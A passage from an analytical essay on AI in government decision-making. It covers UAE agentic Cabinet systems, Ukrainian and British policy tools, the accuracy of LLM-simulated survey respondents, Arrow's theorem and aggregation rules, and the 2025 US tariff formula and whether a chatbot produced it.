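At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a separate system "to issue Cabinet decisions", supported by agentic AI and the Advisor. Its stated aims are continuity and speed, and it will work "within a governed framework". The announcement doesn't specify who makes the decisions. The system might only draft and circulate what ministers have already agreed, it might put a decision into effect unless a minister objects, or it might settle some routine matters alone. 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي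 في الإمارات* (2026), an Arabic report from the same day, uses nearly the same wording and doesn't specify this either. To place the system on the scale of authority, an outsider would need to know whether ministers must approve every decision, whether their silence counts as approval, and which subjects the system may not touch.

In January 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said that AI may inform decisions but that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). This was three months before the agentic plan and just over seven months before the Cabinet approved the new system. In September the experts quoted by WAM said that the Advisor would not replace ministers' judgement, and an AI specialist told 24.ae that people would remain answerable for the final decision. Neither the experts nor the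 specialist was a minister who could commit the Cabinet to these assurances.

The official wording on autonomy has varied too. In May 2026, the Dubai Protocol Department's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) described models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently". When the Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, the target was to move 50% of operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The later phrase sounds more cautious, but it could cover the same systems.

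The assurances and the talk of autonomy might both be accurate if they apply to different kinds of decision. An agent could renew a passport by itself while ministers still set the rules on who is entitled to one. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, described a similar division in October. In Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), he said that about 70% of government services could tolerate some use of AI and that the other 30% were too risky to automate. No agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood, "especially at this point". Every agent must also connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, and people and other agents audit it continuously.

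But Al Olama was talking about services, and it isn't clear that his rule covers the Cabinet's own system. The meeting that approved that system also reviewed policies on the labour market and wage protection, which affect many people's livelihoods. If the rule applied there, no agent could decide those policies. The control tower doesn't resolve this either, because a log of what an agent did doesn't establish who had the right to decide. Even full human control would protect Emiratis less than it protects citizens of a democracy, because Emiratis can't vote the Cabinet out.

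### Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation is testing a more limited system that reads government acts and reports their effects in a table, according to an interview with acting minister Oleksandr Borniakov relayed in 24 Kanal's *Майбутнє без помилок*. It identifies who gains from an act, such as the state, an industrial group or a particular business, and rates the effect on citizens and on business as positive, neutral or negative. The ministry hopes to give the prime minister and the speaker of parliament a short AI brief on every Cabinet decision and bill before final approval.

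The first part could be very useful to a prime minister who doesn't know that a dull technical resolution will enrich one company. The ratings are cruder, since "positive for citizens" could describe a fuel scheme that gives most households £10 and costs a few £300. A reader would also need to see who loses. The ministry acknowledges that the results are not yet fully reliable and says a person still makes the final decision.

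The same report raises the bigger possibility of a model proposing a state budget. In its example, the goals are 2% growth, no cut in military spending and higher pay for soldiers. These goals don't specify who pays, so the model would have to find the money by cutting spending on pensions or roads, or by raising taxes. Unless somebody had ranked those options, it would be making one of the hardest value judgements in the budget. Parliament could still reject the proposal, but the model would have made the first choice about who should lose, even though its role was only to recommend.

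The British innovation charity Nesta has developed Policy Atlas, which finds and summarises policy evidence from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which 10 people at the Cabinet Office and 40 at the health department used it for several weeks on live policy questions. A former deputy director at the Cabinet Office wanted a tool like this to counter the "parochial nature of UK policy" by adding ideas from abroad.

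The evaluation consists of usage data, comments and short interviews. Users mostly valued the speed. A research officer at the health department said that Policy Atlas had saved a great deal of time in finding out what other countries do and how strong the evidence was, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. This fits the proposed division of work well, since the tool sped up the search and left the judgement to people. However, a faster search saves little time overall if weighing the evidence takes most of the week.

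Nesta was assessing its own product, and the methods it describes include no comparison with officials who worked without the tool. The pilots therefore show that some officials found the tool helpful, but not that it improved the advice ministers received, let alone the policies.

On the four levels of authority, the Emirati, Ukrainian and British systems compare as follows:

| System | What it does | Level of authority |
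|---|---|---|
| Policy Atlas, Britain | Finds and summarises evidence | Informs |
| Ukraine's trial | Rates the effects of government acts | Informs |
| Cabinet AI Advisor, UAE | Assesses each subject and makes a recommendation | Recommends |
| System for issuing Cabinet decisions, UAE | Supports the issuing of decisions | Unclear from the published description |
| Service agents, UAE | Carry out low-risk tasks such as passport renewals | Planned to decide alone, in single cases |

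### The objection that people add error and delay

People who want the model to decide think that limiting it to advice wastes much of its value. Suppose gas prices jump in November. The model calculates a new fuel payment that night, but ministers take six weeks to agree and publish the change, and poor households face the higher bills until January. If the ministers approve the same figure, nobody has gained from their involvement.

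A formula like the one that ties pensions to prices is a fairly good remedy for this kind of delay. Parliament sets the formula in advance, with an upper limit, and a program applies it overnight. This works only for events that somebody foresaw. In other emergencies ministers can also act quickly, sometimes too quickly, as Gilbert's story about Downing Street suggests. A pilot would have delayed Transforming Rehabilitation, but it might have shown the ministry that it could not measure what it was buying.

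Error is harder to deal with, because a minister who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones will make the results worse when she overrules the good ones. One answer is to require written reasons whenever she departs from the system's recommendation, and to compare her record with the system's over several years. But if she has to explain only her rejections, accepting becomes easier, and she may start to accept recommendations she doubts. She should therefore have to explain her acceptances too. That takes more time, which is what the critics complain about.

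### The objection that the adviser frames the choice

Opponents of AI government worry that an adviser can control a decision without making it. If a model lists three ways to help with fuel bills and leaves out insulation, the minister can't choose insulation unless somebody else suggests it.

Part of this influence comes from choices that look technical. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026) tested four ways of using AI to read 63 United Nations documents, such as pasting a document into a chat window or running a whole archive through a commercial model. It found no technical criterion for deciding which method to use, though the choice affects the evidence a government acts on. Whoever picks the software can therefore influence a minister's options.

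The timing of a model's advice also matters. Former advisers at 10 Downing Street told Nesta's researchers that they would like a quick view of the evidence before asking a department to work on an idea. This is a sensible use of a model, but a poor summary at that stage could end a good proposal before any specialist had looked at it, and the minister might never learn of it.

Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports that models already summarise British ministers' briefings and that text written by a model has reached an act of parliament. He describes "a quiet handing over of control" in the advice behind government decisions, and stresses that the underlying models come from the United States and China. Most of his sources spoke anonymously, so readers can't easily check how far this has gone. His concern about ownership is close to Fourie and colleagues' principle of control. A government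 that chooses neither its model nor the terms of use has little say in how its ministers' advice changes.

Defenders can fairly reply that human advisers have always framed ministers' choices. A private secretary decides which papers go into the minister's box, and a department can bury an option it dislikes in an appendix. But ministers usually know these biases. They expect the finance ministry to resist spending and the health ministry to ask for more, and they can check one department's advice against another's. If every department relies on the same model, all their briefings may omit the same things. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence that they were right.

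Departments could reduce this risk by using different models, although models trained on similar text may share the same gaps. Officials could also write their own list of options before looking at the model's, which would maintain the skills they need to work without the model. If the lists match, the officials have lost perhaps an hour. If only one list includes insulation, somebody has to explain the difference before the minister sees either.

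## Can a model predict how people will respond?

Any ranking of fuel schemes depends on estimates of what households will think and do, whoever wrote the list of options. A government can get those estimates by having a model summarise what people have said in letters, surveys and consultations, or simulate what they would say if asked. Anyone can check whether a summary misreports people by going back to the originals, but a simulation has no originals to check because nobody gave the answers it produces.

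Predicting people's opinion of a policy is also different from predicting their behaviour under it. A pensioner may tell a pollster that she approves of the targeted payment, then never claim it because the form requires bank statements she can't find. Her neighbour may object to the price cap on principle, then leave his heating on all night once the cap takes effect. The cost of each scheme depends on behaviour, but most of the evidence about models concerns how well they predict opinions.

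### Summarising what people said

US government agencies invite public comments on proposed regulations, and some now use models to sort the comments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,260 comments about a rule on what food shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. They asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether each comment supported the rule and what its main argument was.

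The models identified support or opposition correctly 91% to 96% of the time when checked against 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves. But all four agreed on the main argument for only 1.4% of the comments, even when software treated labels with different wording but the same meaning as a match. For 78% of the comments, the models gave three or four different arguments between them. Switching to another model changed the results more than rewording the prompt did.

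The researchers then made the models choose from 17 categories that experts had drawn up for the same comments. Full agreement rose to 29.9%, and the models' accuracy ranged from 41% to 70%. Najera and colleagues think the fixed list hid much of the disagreement without resolving it, because a comment that makes three arguments still has to go into one category.

In one comment, a convenience store worker argued that having to display a set number of every product at all times would make perishable food spoil. One model labelled this "Inventory waste", and the other three labelled it as a burden or impact on small businesses. All four labels are defensible, but an official who reads "small business impact" learns only that shops are unhappy, while "inventory waste" suggests a remedy, such as a lower minimum for fresh food.

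People don't agree on these labels either. In a sample of 40 comments, a human annotator changed 21 labels after seeing the models' versions, and nine of the new labels expressed ideas that neither the annotator nor the models had offered in the first round. The study had only one annotator and covered one fairly technical regulation, so models might disagree more or less elsewhere. Najera and colleagues recommend keeping every model's label and sending the comments that the models label differently to a person. This is a sensible use of the disagreement, and it costs little more than relying on one model.

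Even a perfect summary of a consultation covers only the people who wrote in. It leaves out a lodger who never heard about it, which is one reason simulation is attractive.

### From voter types to simulated respondents

The Simulmatics Corporation, which opened in New York in February 1959, sold an early form of simulation to American politicians. Its researchers, led by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, gathered election returns and opinion surveys going back to 1952. According to History News Network's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, they sorted voters into 480 types and issues into 52 clusters, making nearly 25,000 combinations. One type was Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower-income women. Digital Trends reports that once the punch cards were ready, the company needed about 40 minutes to simulate how each type would respond to a candidate's position.

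Simulmatics advised John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign to take a strong position on civil rights and talk openly about his Catholicism. It expected an anti-Catholic backlash to win him the support of voters worried about prejudice. Kennedy did confront the prejudice, but as The Christian Science Monitor's *How a tiny company paved the way for Big Tech* notes, he might have done so anyway. The historian Jill Lepore, who wrote a book about Simulmatics, regards most of the company's results as common sense.

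Simulmatics had to work from questions that pollsters had already asked. A large language model can answer a new one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, set out the basic method for making simulated respondents:

1. Take a real person's details from a survey, such as age, race, sex, income and party.
2. Turn them into a short backstory in the first person ("Politically, I am a strong Republican").
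3. Add a question and have the model continue the text.
4. Repeat this for thousands of people and count the answers.

This can work because a language model generates each word based on the text before it. If that text includes a backstory about a conservative farmer, the model is more likely to generate words that such a farmer might write.

The profiles have to come from a representative survey, because the model's training text over-represents some people. The calculation is another weighted sum, in which each profile's weight is its share of the population.

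Suppose 30% of adults are pensioners, and 80% of pensioners and 50% of everyone else favour the universal payment. Overall support is 24 + 35 = 59%. If only 10% of the simulated respondents were pensioners, the same opinions would give 8 + 45 = 53%. Correct profiles fix this error, but they don't correct wrong predictions about what pensioners think.

Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to simulate Americans. In one test, real and simulated Americans each listed four words to describe supporters of the two main parties, and 2,873 other people judged the lists. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the model's. The simulated answers were therefore about as convincing as the real ones, but a list can sound as if a Republican wrote it without reflecting how many Republicans think that way.

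The method also leaves the researcher several choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail, and the way the model answers on a scale. An official who disliked one set of simulated opinions could easily try another setting.

Researchers have already extended these simulations from elections to policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, simulated how people with different skills would evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, using profiles based on an international survey of adult skills.

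### Tests against real people

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the profiles of people in a large American election survey and had it rate political and social groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings came close to the real ones, but ChatGPT's answers varied less than real people's did. When the researchers estimated how ratings depended on characteristics such as age and party, nearly half of the estimates differed significantly from those in the real survey. The same prompt also gave different results within three months.

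A short profile leaves out most of what makes people different, so later researchers gave models more information about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, to simulate each person's answers to questions it hasn't seen them answer.

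On 150 questions from a standard social survey, the simulation matched 60.4% of people's answers when it had only their demographic details, 69.4% when it had their interviews, and 72.8% when it had their interviews and other survey answers. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

Researchers often divide the simulation's score by the human one, which gives 92% here. Picking the most common answer every time, without knowing anything about the person, matched 59.3%, or 75% on the same measure. It is fairer to compare the simulation with that guess. Demographic details added about one percentage point to it, while the interviews and surveys together took the simulation two-thirds of the way from the guess to human consistency. That is a real improvement, but a government that has two hours with each of a thousand people could simply ask them about the fuel payment. Simulations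 become more useful when the government has a new question every week.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results for "digital twins", which are simulations of particular people. The researchers gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share misinformation.

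| What the model knew about each person | Closeness to the person's answers (1 = identical) | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The first column of figures measures how close each twin's answer was to the person's on the scale. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation, so they were roughly as accurate as a poll of ten people.

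These results differ from those of earlier twin studies partly because the studies measured accuracy differently. Some earlier studies correlated each person's answers with the simulation's across many questions, and a simulation can score well on that measure just by giving answers that are popular with everyone. Peng and colleagues also used new questions, which makes their study closer to a test on an untried policy. They mostly used GPT-4.1, from April 2025, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall.

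Models look stronger when the task is to predict the average effect of an experiment. Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 American survey experiments with about 105,000 participants and 476 measured effects. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and the result also held for experiments that weren't yet published when the model was trained. But the predicted effects were generally too large. Such predictions could help a ministry decide which of two leaflets explains a payment better, but they are less useful for deciding whether the better leaflet is worth printing, because that depends on the size of the effect.

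The newest test is in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), which describes a small system that can run on a laptop. The system predicted whether a group would lean towards or away from an answer with 84.3% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for Claude Opus 5, 80.9% for Opus 5.5, 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics, and about 50% for guessing.

The European system's gains look smaller in percentage points. On unseen questions from surveys it had already seen, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with about 5.6% if the national figure were used for every group. On entirely new questions, its error was 4.7%, while the two Claude models had lower errors of 3.3% and 3.7%.

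How well a model predicts responses also depends heavily on the topic. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which simulated customers ranked the products almost as consistently as real customers did. It also cites a simulation of a European social survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages rose from −0.03, effectively zero, to 0.52 once the researchers told the model which country each person lived in. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's samples for a less-studied country still diverged meaningfully from human ones, regardless of the method used to generate them.

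### What a good average can hide

A simulation can get the average right and still be wrong about nearly everybody. If half of households would heat their homes for two extra hours a day and the other half wouldn't change anything, the average increase is one hour. A simulation in which every household adds one hour would match that average without predicting any household's response correctly.

Models tend towards this kind of uniformity. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model correctly described a 70–30 split between two answers, but gave the majority answer all 200 times it was asked to give one answer. Peng and colleagues' twins varied less than their human counterparts on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

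The usual way of scoring simulations can even reward a model for leaving out the minority. Suppose 70% of people with the same profile would answer yes. A model that always answers yes matches 70% of them. A model that answers yes at random 70% of the time gets the split right but matches only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A government can partly avoid this problem by asking the model to estimate the split instead of simulating one person at a time, but the split doesn't show who the other 30% are.

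This matters most when a policy would harm the minority. Suppose a price cap covers only normal use, with a higher rate above it. Out of a thousand households, 950 could manage and 50 couldn't, including a man who runs a dialysis machine at home. His age, income and address don't reveal that he has the machine. If the simulation gives the most likely answer for each profile, it will predict that all one thousand households can manage. It will be right about 95% of them, and the policy will look safe.

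Peng and colleagues' twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, the people a fuel scheme is supposed to help. The twins were more willing than the people they modelled to pay taxes for better healthcare, and more favourable to government regulation of fees. If the same were true for fuel, a tax-funded payment or a price cap would look more popular than it was.

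### Behaviour under a new policy

Behaviour is harder to predict than opinion, partly because people don't always do what they say. When Park and colleagues simulated choices in the economic games, where participants had real money at stake, the interviews and surveys did not make the predictions more accurate. The average error was 0.27 with demographic details alone and 0.29 with all the data, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeat choices. The simulated players' choices were also closer than real people's to those that would earn the most money.

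A simulated pensioner with the same tendency would know about the fuel payment, understand the form and send it in on time. A forecast based on such pensioners would overestimate the number of claims, and therefore how well the targeted payment would reach poor households.

A simulation can also look better than it is when the model has already learned the result it is predicting. People often stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, so pension schemes that enrol workers automatically keep most of them. Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The model had probably learned the classic result from published research, which it could not do for a policy that nobody has tried.

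Predictions based on accurate records of past behaviour can still be wrong, because people change what they do when policy changes. The American economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic forecasting in 1976, and it is now called the Lucas critique. His best-known example was the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In many past records, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by allowing a little more inflation.

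An invented version shows what goes wrong. Suppose that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. For years people expect 2% inflation. Whenever inflation happens to reach 4%, unemployment is 6 − 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 5%. A forecaster who studies the records advises the government to keep inflation at 4%, and for a while it works. Then workers and firms come to expect 4% and build it into wages and prices. Unemployment goes back to 6 − 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 6%, and inflation is still 4%. The records were accurate, but they came from a period when people had different expectations, and the policy itself changed those expectations. Many rich countries had rising inflation and rising unemployment together in the 1970s.

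Winter fuel payments could work the same way. If the government raises the payment whenever gas prices jump, households may come to expect it and put off insulating their lofts. Records of earlier winters wouldn't show this, because households had no reason to expect the increase then. A language model is open to the same problem, since it learned from text that people wrote under past policies.

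Lucas wanted forecasters to start from people's aims and limits, which change less than their habits, and work out what they would do under new rules. The simulated workers in the AI Economist adapted to each new tax in roughly this way. A language model may also do this, since it can read the new rules and consider what a household would gain by waiting. This is probably the best argument for using simulated respondents instead of a formula fitted to old data. But the method requires predicting how far people will pursue their own advantage, and the evidence from the games suggests that simulations overestimate this.

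### When people know that their answers count

People have little to gain by lying in an ordinary survey, but they have more to gain when their answers affect what the government pays them. If a model sets next winter's fuel payment from what households report about their heating, people have a reason to exaggerate how cold they are. Firms and campaign groups can also organise replies. Najera and colleagues had to remove duplicate form letters before choosing their sample of 40 comments, but a campaign can now use a model to word every letter differently.

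Simulated respondents have nothing to gain from a policy, but they are built from material supplied by people who do. If an interview is used to build a person's digital twin, and the twin helps to set her benefits, she has the same reason to exaggerate in the interview as she would in a survey. A lobby group could also publish large amounts of text in the hope that future models trained on it will present the group's opinions as the public's.

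In 1948, Dubarle suggested that predictions would be more stable if most people were unaware of the game. Keeping forecasts secret might make them more accurate, but then people could not correct forecasts about themselves.

### Conditions for using simulations

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) warns that both accurate and inaccurate simulations can do harm. An accurate model of how immigrants behave could be used to improve services for them, but it could also help a hostile government find the most effective way to deport them. An inaccurate simulation can mislead well-meaning officials, who have no good way to check it because nobody can observe the results of policies that a government didn't adopt.

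Luo and colleagues propose three conditions:

- **Don't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings.** Developers should check them against what the communities themselves report, because past records may reflect discriminatory policies. If they can't, they should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently in the policy record.
- **Don't simulate people without their participation.** The people affected should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model. Afterwards they should get the results in plain language and a formal way to contest them.
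- **Don't simulate without accountability.** The official record should name whoever commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and checked it. The body that commissioned it should not control the checking.

These conditions would remove much of the speed and low cost that make simulation attractive. If officials have to find lodgers, consult them about the scenarios and compare the results with their experience, they may learn most of what they need before the program runs. The condition on marginalised groups could also backfire, because leaving a group out can make it easier for ministers to forget, and a prominent warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Still, the conditions are reasonable for a simulation that will help decide who gets money, because a mistake could leave people in cold homes.

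They seem too demanding for early, exploratory work. Barnett and colleagues argue that officials can use simulation to find options worth closer study before they pay for something as expensive as a randomised trial. They want it to support decision-makers early in planning, never to replace them. Luo and colleagues also consider simulations useful for finding weak points, for example in the evacuation plan for a large event.

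Looking for problems requires much less of the simulation than forecasting does. Suppose one of a thousand simulated lodgers objects that the payment will go to his landlord. Officials can check this within a day by reading the draft rules and calling a tenants' group, even if they don't know whether the simulation is representative. If the objection is wrong, they have lost a few hours.

Officials can't check a lack of objections in the same way. If a thousand simulated households accept the price cap, the cap may be harmless, or the model may have repeated the majority answer a thousand times. To approve the cap on this result, or to drop a rival scheme that simulated households disliked, officials would need the model to be accurate about minorities and behaviour, and the tests have not found that it is. A small pilot that included homes with medical equipment would be slower, but it could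 find the man with the dialysis machine.

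## Can a model weigh competing interests without taking sides?

A pilot scheme could find the man with the dialysis machine, and an accurate forecast could show what the price cap would cost him and save his neighbours. The government would still have to decide how much his loss should count against their savings. A model that belongs to no class, region or party and has no stake in the result would still need a rule for comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and different rules lead to different policies from the same facts.

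### Three rules and two policies

Suppose a country has three groups of equal size, all equally well off, and must choose between two policies. Policy A would raise the groups' wellbeing by 10, 10 and 1 points. Policy B would raise each group's wellbeing by 6 points. Everyone accepts these figures.

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gains | 21 | 18 | A |
| Look only at the group that ends up worst off | 1 | 6 | B |
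| Multiply the gains | 100 | 216 | B |

The utilitarian rule is to add the gains. It assumes that a point of wellbeing is worth the same whoever receives it, so the 8 extra points that A gives the first two groups outweigh the 5 points the third loses. B would win if each of the third group's points counted more than 1.6 times as much as anyone else's. Distributional weights make this kind of adjustment in cost-benefit analysis.

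The rule about the worst-off group is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, although he meant it for a society's basic institutions rather than for individual policies. It assumes that no gain to the better-off can make up for a loss to the worst-off, so Policy A would still lose even if it gave the first two groups a thousand points each.

The rule of multiplying the gains comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. It gives equal weight to equal percentage changes in gains, so doubling one group's gain matters as much as doubling another's. The rule needs no common unit, because measuring one group's wellbeing on a scale ten times as large multiplies both totals by ten and doesn't change their order. But it needs an agreed starting point. If officials measure from a position 10 points lower for every group, A scores 20 × 20 × 11 = 4,400 and B scores 16 × 16 ×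 16 = 4,096, so A now ranks higher. Ministers could make this kind of change by comparing a new fuel payment with no payment at all instead of with last winter's.

The result also depends on how people are grouped. If the records combine the second and third groups, their average gain under A is 5.5. Multiplying the gains then favours A, even if the combined group counts twice (10 × 5.5 × 5.5 = 302.5, against 216). Lodgers could disappear from a calculation this way without anyone deciding to ignore them.

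A model can quickly apply all three rules, and it might find an option that removes the need to choose between them. A policy C with gains of 8, 8 and 7 would beat both A and B on every rule, with a sum of 23, a lowest gain of 7 and a product of 448. Finding such options is probably the most useful thing a model can do about conflicting interests. C would still have opponents, because the first two groups would each gain more from A, and together they could outvote the third.

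### Arrow's theorem

A government could try to avoid choosing between these rules by asking people to rank the policies and having a model combine the rankings. The trouble with this shows up with only three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | Universal payment | Targeted payment | Price cap |
| Working families | Targeted payment | Price cap | Universal payment |
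| Tenants | Price cap | Universal payment | Targeted payment |

The universal payment beats the targeted payment by two groups to one, and the targeted payment beats the price cap by the same margin. But the price cap also beats the universal payment by two to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner. If the first vote is between the two payments, the universal payment wins but then loses to the cap. If the first vote is between the targeted payment and the cap, the targeted payment wins but then loses to the universal payment.

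The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is a general problem. His theorem, first published in 1950, applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Each voter ranks all the options consistently, and ties are allowed. No rule for turning the voters' rankings into a ranking for society can then meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings and always produces a complete, consistent ranking. If it places X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it places X at least as high as Z.
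- If every voter prefers X to Y, society's ranking puts X above Y.
- Society's ranking of X against Y depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y, and not on where anyone puts Z.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever the other voters want.

Majority voting breaks the first condition, as the fuel schemes show. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second breaks the third condition. In the table above, every scheme gets three points. If pensioners moved the price cap up to second place, the targeted payment would drop to two points and fall behind the universal payment, though nobody had changed their mind about which of those two payments was better.

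Better software can't get around this theorem, because it applies to any rule for combining rankings. But one option often beats all the others in majority votes, so cycles are not inevitable. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking for any odd number of voters if the options lie along a line, such as payments of £100, £200 and £300, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite.

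The theorem also assumes that the rule receives only rankings. A pensioner who would be dangerously cold without the payment and a taxpayer who finds it mildly annoying supply the same amount of information, one ranking each. If a government could measure how strongly people felt on a scale that was the same for everyone, the theorem would no longer apply, and adding up the gains would satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions that account for strength. The Indian economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if strength is measured separately for each person and the measurements can't be compared between people.

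But once such comparisons between people's gains are possible, too many rules qualify. In the choice between A and B, we assumed full agreement on how much each person gained, and the rules still gave different answers. The comparisons are also partly value judgements, because no measurement can show that six points for a pensioner equal six for a taxpayer.

### The American tariff formula of April 2025

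A published formula can contain value judgements that are easy to miss. On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs, or import taxes, on nearly every country. USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, a short note from the Office of the United States Trade Representative, gave the method:

change in tariff = (*x* − *m*) / (*ε* × *φ* × *m*)

Here *x* is what the United States exports to a country and *m* is what it imports from there. *ε* measures how strongly imports fall when their prices rise, and *φ*, the pass-through, is how much import prices rise for each point of tariff. USTR set *ε* at 4, with a minus sign because higher prices reduce imports, and *φ* at 0.25. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) points out that these two values have no effect on the answer, because 4 times 0.25 is one. The formula therefore reduces to the trade deficit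 with a country divided by imports from it.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, gives an example in *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025). If the United States imports $100 million from a country and exports $50 million to it, the formula gives a tariff of 50%. The government halved this to 25%. It also set a minimum of 10%, even for countries that bought more from the United States than they sold to it. USTR's note does not mention the halving, and it mentions a higher minimum only as something that "might be necessary".

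The biggest judgement in the formula is its target, a deficit of zero with each country. USTR calls the tariff that would achieve this "reciprocal and fair" if the deficit persists because of policies and economic fundamentals. Brent Neiman, an economist at the University of Chicago, rejects this in The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Trump White House cited my research to justify tariffs* (2025). He argues that Americans spend more on Sri Lankan clothes than Sri Lankans spend on American gas turbines because the two countries differ in resources and wealth, and that this is no evidence of unfairness. The formula also gives no weight to American shoppers who would pay more, or to workers in Lesotho, whose exports faced a 50% tariff.

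### The dispute over one number

Most of the public argument was about the pass-through. To support its low figure of 25%, USTR cited a study Neiman had co-written on the 2018–2019 tariffs on China. He and his colleagues found that a 20% tariff raised what importers paid by nearly 19%, a pass-through of about 95%. They also found a much smaller effect on prices at two retailers, which is the result USTR mentioned. Neiman doesn't know where the 25% came from or whether it is related to the study.

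AEI calculated that the study's import-price figure, 0.945, would cut the rates to about a quarter of their level, subject to the 10% floor. No country would then face more than 14%, and most would face exactly 10%. AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) reports a White House official's reply that shoppers choose between a BMW and a Chevrolet by retail price. The official added that *ε* could reasonably have been 2, which would have doubled the tariffs. AEI answered that USTR's note defines *φ* by import prices. It had already argued that it is inconsistent to combine a retail pass-through with a response to import prices.

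Both sides' figures can go into the formula for Vietnam, whose announced rate was 46%:

| Response of imports to prices (*ε*) | Pass-through (*φ*) | Tariff on Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 24% |

Evidence can settle this part of the dispute, at least roughly. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) measured the pass-through of the 2025 tariffs at between 80% and 100%, with a main estimate of 90%, which is far closer to Neiman's figure than to USTR's. Yotov (2026), with two co-authors at the World Bank, estimated how imports of each product respond to tariffs and recalculated the tariffs that would balance trade with each country. For most countries, these were significantly smaller than the tariffs announced in April 2025. But while better measurements of import prices can help calculate the tariff that would balance trade with Vietnam,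 they don't help decide whether the United States should want that balance.

The formula may not have driven the policy. *Trump's tariff formula used the wrong value in its calculations* (Confino, 2025) cites a Washington Post report that Trump personally insisted on the formula. In the opinion of one AEI economist, officials had manipulated the method to get the high tariffs the president wanted. A ranking or formula, whether written by a person or a model, can be used this way to justify a choice somebody has already made.

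### Did a chatbot write it?

Soon after the announcement, X users noticed that chatbots proposed a similar formula. Fortune's *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols* (2025) quotes The Verge's finding that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave a version of the formula when asked for an "easy" way to solve trade deficits and put the country on "an even playing field". Fortune called AI the "best guess so far" about where the formula came from.

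The resemblance is weak evidence. There are few simple ways to turn a trade deficit into a tariff, so a hurried official and a chatbot could easily reach the same one separately. Gizmodo's *Did Trump Use ChatGPT to Determine Disastrous New Tariffs?* adds that chatbots imitate what appears often online. The chatbots' answers also didn't all match. Washington Examiner's *Did ChatGPT write US tariff policy?* quotes one from Claude that divides the deficit by total trade instead of by imports, which would give 33% instead of 50% in AEI's example. The headline of Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* is stronger than its text, which says only that the figure "may have come from" an AI system.

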